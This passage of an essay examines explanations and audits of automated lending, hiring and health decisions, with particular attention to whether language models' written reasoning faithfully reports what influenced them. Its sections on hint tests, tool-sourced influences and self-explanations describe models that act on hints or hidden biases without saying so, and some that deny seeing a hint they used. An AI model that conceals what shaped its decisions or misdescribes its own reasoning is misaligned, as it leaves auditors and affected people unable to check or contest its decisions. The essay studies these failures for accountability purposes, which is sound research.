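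The case for what-if access is weaker. A company could give the kind of explanation the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested in Dun & Bradstreet using only variations it chose itself, but Ana needs the variation in which her job is recorded correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation may include letting people query the model. Stewart reads current law more narrowly and says neither the GDPR in practice nor the American rules on credit reports let people test whether correcting a disputed entry would change the decision.

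Access to information about model multiplicity has the least legal support. Freiesleben and colleagues derive it from a broad reading of "explanation" and from the GDPR's non-binding recital 71, under which companies should minimise the risk of errors. A bank that has trained only one model may not have the information. Ana could still use the directive to request a review and attach proof of her job, though the bank would be the first to judge whether that proof was good enough.

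## What do auditors need to see?

Ana can dispute her refusal with one record and one rerun of the model, but an auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats women unfairly has to compare thousands of decisions. The bank might send accurate letters about their jobs to a woman and a man it refused, even if its clerks record women's jobs as unstable far more often than men's. Whether the auditor can discover this depends on what the bank has to let the auditor examine.

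### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows several terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its internal calculations, while grey-box access is limited to part of it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how people built and use the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results. For automated decisions, it helps to separate data on real cases from the organisation's other records.

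| What the auditor sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | How the model responds to the changes tried | Whether its scores fit people's real situations |
| Real cases and what happened to the people | Whether equal scores mean the same thing for different groups | How the model arrives at the scores |
| The model's internals | What the model has learned, including some rare failures | Whether it predicts the right thing |
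| The organisation's records | Who chose the target and threshold, and what staff did with the scores | How the model treats cases nobody has tested |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests depend too much on which inputs the auditor happens to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves.

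Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different kinds of access help an auditor. They trained 1,650 small models and had an auditing program estimate how far each model's average prediction differed between two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing program was reasonably large. Access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference between the groups can be calculated from outputs alone, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

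Suppose the bank approves 40 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. If an auditor samples *n* of each, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60+0.35\times0.65}{n}}$$

With 100 of each, that is 6.8 percentage points, more than the gap itself. With 10,000 of each, it is 0.7 points.

An audited company can influence the explanations it supplies, so auditors need independent evidence to check them against. Access to the model's internals helps. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the auditing program had to judge whether a reported answer was the model's actual answer to the question. With only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, however many it saw. With full access to the internals, its chance of rating a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one rose from 50 to about 69 per cent on average. These models had only five inputs,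 so the exact figures won't carry over to a bank's model.

### Experiments with paired cases

An auditor who sees only outputs can still run a controlled experiment, the method that Awad, Levine and colleagues wanted to borrow from psychology. The most common version in hiring audits comes from labour economics. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

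Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of test on 14 language models. They made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager, considered one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

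GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to only the White-named candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and to only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, these 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

$$\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}\approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

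None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training methods caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one older model, and this kind of experiment doesn't show why a model behaves as it does.

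Auditors who compare paired cases need the two to differ only in the trait under test. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", while the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When both versions of 300 résumés were given the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

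An audit's results also depend on which question the auditor asks. The same models recommended only slightly more managerial jobs to men, so an auditor who looked only at job recommendations would have found little. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction, and asking the models to rank people instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did. An auditor of Ana's bank should therefore use the bank's application form and ask for the same score the bank uses.

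### The health-care algorithm

A paired experiment that changed only patients' race would have found nothing wrong with the algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), because race was not one of its inputs. American health systems used the commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile for enrolment.

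Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access. They knew the algorithm's inputs and target, and could link the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their later costs and medical records. They asked whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average, whatever their race. For a score *R* and an outcome *Y*, this means

$$E[Y\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[Y\mid R,\text{White}]$$

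Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs of care, but Black patients were sicker. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

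This happened because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, as was usual in the industry, while hospitals used its output as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons such as poor transport, less trust in the health system and doctors' attitudes. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

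To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent for avoidable cost and 26.7 per cent for chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Combining health with cost in the target reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

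A correct feature attribution would not have revealed any of this. Suppose a model predicts a patient's cost next year as $1,000 + $500 × chronic conditions + 0.8 × last year's spending, and a hospital offers extra help to patients with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Carla and Denise are equally ill, but Denise found it harder to get appointments. The reference patient has two chronic conditions and spent $5,000 last year, so the model predicts $6,000.

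| Patient | Conditions | Last year's spending | Prediction | Share for conditions | Share for spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4 | $10,000 | 11,000 | +1,000 | +4,000 |
| Denise | 4 | $7,500 | 9,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 |

Both attributions are exactly right, and race would correctly get a share of zero in each. They explain the predicted cost, but the mistake was using cost to measure need. A counterfactual might have made someone suspicious, since Denise would have qualified if she had spent $1,250 more. But only data on many patients' health and race could show that this happened more often to Black patients.

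*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) proposes calculating how much each feature contributes to a measure of unfairness, rather than to one person's score. The result still depends on choosing the right measure. An auditor who checked only whether people with equal scores had equal costs would have found almost no unfairness to attribute to the features.

Human review did not solve the problem either. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

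### Audits of public systems

The health-care study covered one algorithm, but many public decisions pass through several people and programs. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, for the auditing firm Eticas. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst chooses search terms, looks for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and draws up a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

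Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when the audit separated them by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
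| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. EU law has no such number.

The audit could not establish what caused these gaps. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so some of the difference may reflect qualifications. TalentClue's matching method was secret even from Barcelona Activa, but even a perfect explanation of its ranking would have covered only one step of the process. The platform also let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. The data contained almost no candidates over 55, who make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce, and the audit could not determine whether the service had excluded them or someone had removed them from the data.

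The overall gap between men and women on shortlists shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the result of a single audit would have depended on its date. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor such systems continuously. Auditing firms would benefit from continuous monitoring, but the figures support the recommendation.

Auditors sometimes need to know how people got into the data before they can interpret the results. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports an audit of a Latin American government's model for finding children who need protection. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identification number and were probably missing from the records, so the gap may mean that the model was overlooking the children who most needed help,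 not that it was biased against citizens.

### Decisions that pass through several companies

Barcelona Activa could not fully explain its shortlists because another company held part of the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes this as a common problem under EU law. The company that owes someone an explanation may depend on a software supplier, a cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model, and possibly none of them has the whole record. Businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or documents the system looked up. If a supplier has since updated the model, it may be impossible to find out which version produced a disputed decision.

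According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a model's owner typically has full access to it, a company that uses the model has its own logs, and a regulator who arrives after an incident has only inputs and outputs unless others cooperate. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes stronger whistleblower protections because trade secrecy can keep outsiders from examining a system at all.

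Good records would make later audits much easier. For each decision, Ana's bank could store the features it used, the model version, the score, the threshold and any change a loan officer made. It could then rerun her application years later with her job corrected. It should also record why it chose the target and threshold. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) recommends reviewability, a framework in which organisations keep such records from the decision to commission a system through to its later investigation. In the health-care case, the records would have included the choice of cost as the target before any patient was scored.

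### Can explanations shift the blame?

Lima and colleagues support such records partly because they think post-hoc explanations can obscure who is responsible. People tend to blame someone for acting on bad reasons. A system that appears to give reasons may therefore seem to deserve blame itself, even though its developers chose its data and target.

Explanations can also move blame onto the affected person. If Ana's bank tells her that a stable job would have got her the loan, the refusal sounds like something she could have prevented. But the bank chose the threshold and how much a job counts, and its clerk entered her job wrongly. People may also blame the loan officer, who is closest to the decision. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this, because they decide what an explanation contains.

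The argument is mostly theoretical, and experiments on blame have had mixed results. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that chose a harmful way to carry out a harmless request, and they blamed the system more than its user. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Neither result shows how an explanation from the system would affect blame. Researchers could test this by showing people the same wrong refusal with and without an explanation and asking whom they blame.

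The bank could reduce the risk by stating its own part in the decision. Its letter to Ana could add that the bank set the 60-point threshold, that its staff recorded her as having no stable job, and that a named department will correct the record if it is wrong.

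## Can language models explain their own decisions?

Ana's bank could have a language model write that letter, and the same model could decide her application. It would read her covering letter, her bank statements and the loan officer's notes, recommend approval or refusal, and give its reasons in fluent paragraphs. This could help Ana, because the scorer had no feature for the permanent job she starts next month, but a language model can take it into account if she mentions it.

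The drawback is that nobody could list everything that affects the model's decision. Anything in a covering letter can affect it, including the tone, the grammar or the name of a church, and deleting sensitive facts does not reliably stop the model from inferring them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a Singaporean setting, using 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies and activities, and they favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations may have made the bias worse.

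Employers already use language models to screen applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025) name LinkedIn, Indeed and the recruitment startups Mercor and Paradox in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Human reviewers may not catch the models' mistakes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that preferred candidates of one race. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

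An explanation of a language model's decision can come from the reasoning the model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought. It can also come from the reasons the model gives when asked afterwards, or from researchers who analyse the model's internal computation.

### The hint test

A language model's written reasoning may or may not reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers test this by planting a known influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

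Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first gave each model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Young then asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

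If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges them in 80 of those cases, the rate is 40 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models that never mentioned the cue in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports tests of newer models trained to reason at length. Young extended these tests to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

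| Test | Model | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Young, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| Young, 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

The two studies report very different rates for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the studies judged acknowledgement differently. Judging the same 10,276 influenced answers a second way raised Young's overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. So the rates are better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a bank's model would leave something out of its explanation. Acknowledgement rates also varied by type of hint, at 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion but only 35.5 per cent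 for a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer.

Anthropic had stated in reports on its newer models that these models followed hints too rarely for the test to work. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study run largely by an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found this to be mistaken. All thirty models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, changed some answers to match wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hints. But the companies release only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

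In all thirty models, the reasoning acknowledged hints less often when they pointed to the right answer. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 when the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint.

Models that work as agents also look things up in emails, files and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested what happens when an influence arrives this way. They gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. If answers follow the preference in a share *F* of cases, and the reasoning records the decision in a share *R* of those, the share that follows it silently is

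$$F\,(1-R)$$

With *F* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.6, that is 20 per cent. In every model, *R* was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. *R* was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably raise *R*. A model that found a dislike of self-employed applicants in the loan officer's emails might therefore refuse such applicants without writing down why.

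### Influences missing from hiring and loan decisions

Models' explanations can also omit influences more realistic than a professor's opinion in an exam question, such as race, gender and religion. Karvonen and Marks had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. When they added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the instructions warned against bias. Changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

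In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences. One language model reads a sample of applications and lists factors that might affect the decisions. The software then edits the applications to run a paired test of each factor. It reports a factor if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites that factor in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

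Researchers tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of cases. Two other models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, a bias that an auditor using a standard list of protected groups would not have looked for.

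To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants. The method detected 85 per cent of these biases. It can find only influences that a person or a model has listed for testing, and its edits may change more than intended. It also measures average effects, so it could show that religion affects the bank's decisions without showing that religion affected Ana's.

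Ana might see only the final answer, not the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to that hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases, only the reasoning contained such words. In another 11.8 per cent, neither text did. GPT-OSS-120B did well in the table above, but none of its 819 final answers mentioned a hint. A bank that sent Ana only the final answer could leave out an influence recorded in its own files.

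### Asking the model afterwards

A model's later account of its decision can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this on cases such as patients who might have heart disease. They showed an observer, itself a language model, one decision and asked it to predict the decision on a real case that differed in one or two facts. They then repeated the question with the first decision's explanation included. If *A* is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *B* its accuracy with it, the score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

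$$\frac{B-A}{1-A}$$

An observer who improves from 70 to 79 per cent gains 9 of a possible 30 points, which is a score of 30 per cent. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations by another model that had given the same answer helped 1.7 to 4.3 points less, so the models seem to have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that self-explanations also improved people's predictions.

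But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one Moral Machine dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. Anyone who read only the first explanation would have thought the model followed a rule that ignores gender, like the German commission's.

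### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also try to follow the model's computation directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in more detail.

A single unit in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a more readable replacement for part of the network. It consists of internal features, which are learned patterns of activity and not recorded facts about a person. Their version had 30 million of these, few of them active at once, and many matched a recognisable concept such as "Texas". To explain one answer, the researchers then

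- run the replacement on the text and add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, wherever its activity differs from the original model's
- calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the answer up or down
- draw the result as a network of arrows, the attribution graph, and remove the weak ones
- group related features by hand and label them
- suppress a group in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

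For example, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

They also asked Claude to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two routes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the model had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

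The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are these successes, and even in them the method captured only a small part of the computation. The original method also did not explain the part of the network that moves information between words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to include it.

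Computing time is another obstacle. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that producing one graph took an average of 23 minutes for one image-generating model and 46 for another, on a single high-end chip. If a language model took as long as the slower one, producing one graph for each of 1,000 loan applications would take 32 days on the same kind of chip. Each graph of a language model also explains the choice of only one word or piece of a word, and the models in Young's hint test typically wrote about 800 to 3,800 of these before answering.

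In 2026 the method spread to more kinds of model. *DifFRACT* applied it to image generation, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to models that take both pictures and text, though human experts still had to derive the final explanation from each graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training the replacement and building graphs. The graphs remain approximate. When *DifFRACT* switched off features one at a time in the two original models, the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.64 for one model and 0.57 for the other.

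Simpler internal analysis can already help with bias. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average internal activity for Black-coded and White-coded names, which gave them a direction that tracks race. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint along it:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

Here *v* is the activity, *u* is the direction, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the candidate's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If the two groups average 6 and 2, every candidate's position is set to 4. Doing the same for gender as well cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) uses internal analysis to trace where such biases come from, and reports that the training meant to make models behave well shifted their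 internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds. This supports Gao and colleagues' suspicion that later training had reversed the preference for White names.

### Useful evidence or plausible text?

One reading of these results is that self-explanations are imperfect but informative. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't describe everything a large network does, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In nearly 90 per cent of cases where a small model had followed a professor's hint, it mentioned the hint at least once when given the same question 16 times. Repetition made little difference for hints in data tags or formatting. They also found that reasoning could carry part of a hint's influence to the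 answer without naming the hint, so it was not merely a justification added afterwards.

The other reading is that self-explanations are plausible text and should carry no weight in a dispute. Claude's account of its addition supports this reading, as do the cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) where models used a hint but wrote that they had seen none. Zaman and Srivastava's distinction would not help Ana much either, because an incomplete account could omit the factor that changed her decision, which is what she most needs to know.

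The evidence for the two readings conflicts less than it seems. Suppose an applicant's religion changes 4 in 100 of the bank's decisions. An explanation that never mentions religion can still help someone predict the other 96, so it would score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure while omitting what a discrimination lawyer is looking for. Mayne and colleagues accept that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, but that is also a general assessment, made by the developer, and can't show what happened in one application.

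Self-explanations therefore deserve some weight when they point to an error, but almost none when a company uses them to deny one. If the model's reasoning mentions that Ana has no stable job, she learns that her record is wrong, whether or not the error caused the refusal. If the bank cites the same reasoning to prove that her religion played no part, the lack of any mention of religion is very weak evidence. Even when the reasoning does mention a factor, what it says about that factor needs checking. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity and then called it irrelevant to the loan.

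The easiest self-explanation to check is a counterfactual one. If the model writes that it would have approved Ana if she had a stable job, the bank can change that detail and run the application again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and counts an explanation as faithful only if the change reverses the model's own decision.

### What Ana and an auditor could obtain today

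Under European law, Ana can ask for her personal data and for an explanation of the procedure the bank "actually applied". An explanation that the model wrote on request would be weak evidence of that procedure. She could argue that the model's reasoning about her is also her personal data, although the EU court's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet concerned scores rather than written reasoning. The bank can save the complete reasoning if it uses an open-weight model, but it may have only a summary to give her if it rents one of the newest closed models.

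A rerun with her job corrected would be more useful to her than either. The bank would need to repeat it many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the bank runs her application 100 times with each version of the record, and the model approves it 10 times with the wrong job and 85 times with the right one. That would be strong evidence that the clerk's mistake mattered, and it wouldn't rely on anything the model wrote about itself.

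An auditor can run paired tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues on any model that accepts queries. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes similar experiments to estimate how much weight a model gives each aspect of a candidate. Anthropic's public tools can produce attribution graphs for small open models such as Gemma-2-2b, but for a closed model the auditor would need the developer's cooperation. The auditor should also ask the bank for every document the model retrieved, since Gema and colleagues found that a model's reasoning is less likely to mention an influence that arrives through a tool.

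## Should consequential decisions be left to models simple enough to read?

Ana's bank might need 200 runs to learn whether the clerk's mistake changed a language model's recommendation, but with the original scorer, one look at the table would be enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models rather than opaque models that come with explanations.

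### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it described the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and that person can't tell. Even an explanation that always matched the model's outputs might give different reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

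This premise applies to stand-in models such as LIME's but not to counterfactuals, which show the original model's actual output. Rudin also objects that even a correct explanation can leave out too much. For example, heat maps of one photograph looked nearly the same whether they explained the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

The second premise is that simple models often match opaque ones on tabular data with meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Studying the results and correcting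 the data improved predictions far more.

Opaque models also cause trouble in daily use. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see inside it may not know that. It also needs more than 130 recorded facts. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, the share of forms with at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 73\%$$

For a form with three entries, like Ana's, it is 3 per cent.

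If both premises hold, an opaque model adds risk without adding accuracy. If the second fails in a field, organisations there have to weigh accuracy against readability.

### Points, rules and curves

A points score adds a few whole numbers. Rudin gives one for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Among its five items, two or more earlier arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. The published risks for each total *s* follow the formula

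$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-s}}$$

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73 per cent risk. A computer selected the items and set their points using data.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. Ana's scorer makes the same eight decisions as this list:

1. If the applicant has no stable job, refuse.
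2. Otherwise, if debt is low, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the credit history is long, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

CORELS, a program that Rudin helped develop, searches for the list *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

When λ, the penalty CORELS applies to each rule, is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules that predicted arrests about as accurately as the COMPAS risk score. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Anyone can see that this list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, and can object to it.

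An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Suppose the curve for time in the current job starts at 0 points, reaches 20 after one year and levels off at 30 after three. A loan officer can read an applicant's points off the plot, and would notice if the curve suddenly fell at ten years. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) compares such models to the scorecards that lenders already use. The last sum, which is optional, adds points for pairs of features, such as the joint bonus in Ana's scorer. Forty features form 780 pairs, so a model that uses all of them is readable only in principle. People can use even a short formula badly, as those who overlooked the apartment with three bathrooms did.

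### Do simple models still match opaque ones?

Rudin's premise about accuracy faces a stronger challenge now than in 2018. Developers have since trained large networks on huge numbers of artificial data tables. A bank, for example, can give such a network its past cases, and the network predicts new ones without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of one family of these networks, describes their processing as opaque.

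*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Its main measure, AUC, is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. The pretrained TabPFN-3 scored highest at 0.764, followed by 0.750 for the best conventional method, the boosted-tree program CatBoost. Further experiments on some of the datasets included logistic regression, which is close to a points score.

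| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 cases per dataset | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Large datasets, 15% default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Large datasets, 0.25% default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

In the second row, TabPFN-3 orders 67 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly than logistic regression does, a difference that would matter to a large lender. With little data or very few defaults, logistic regression roughly ties with CatBoost. It also predicted the overall default rate best, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate by 1.42 points.

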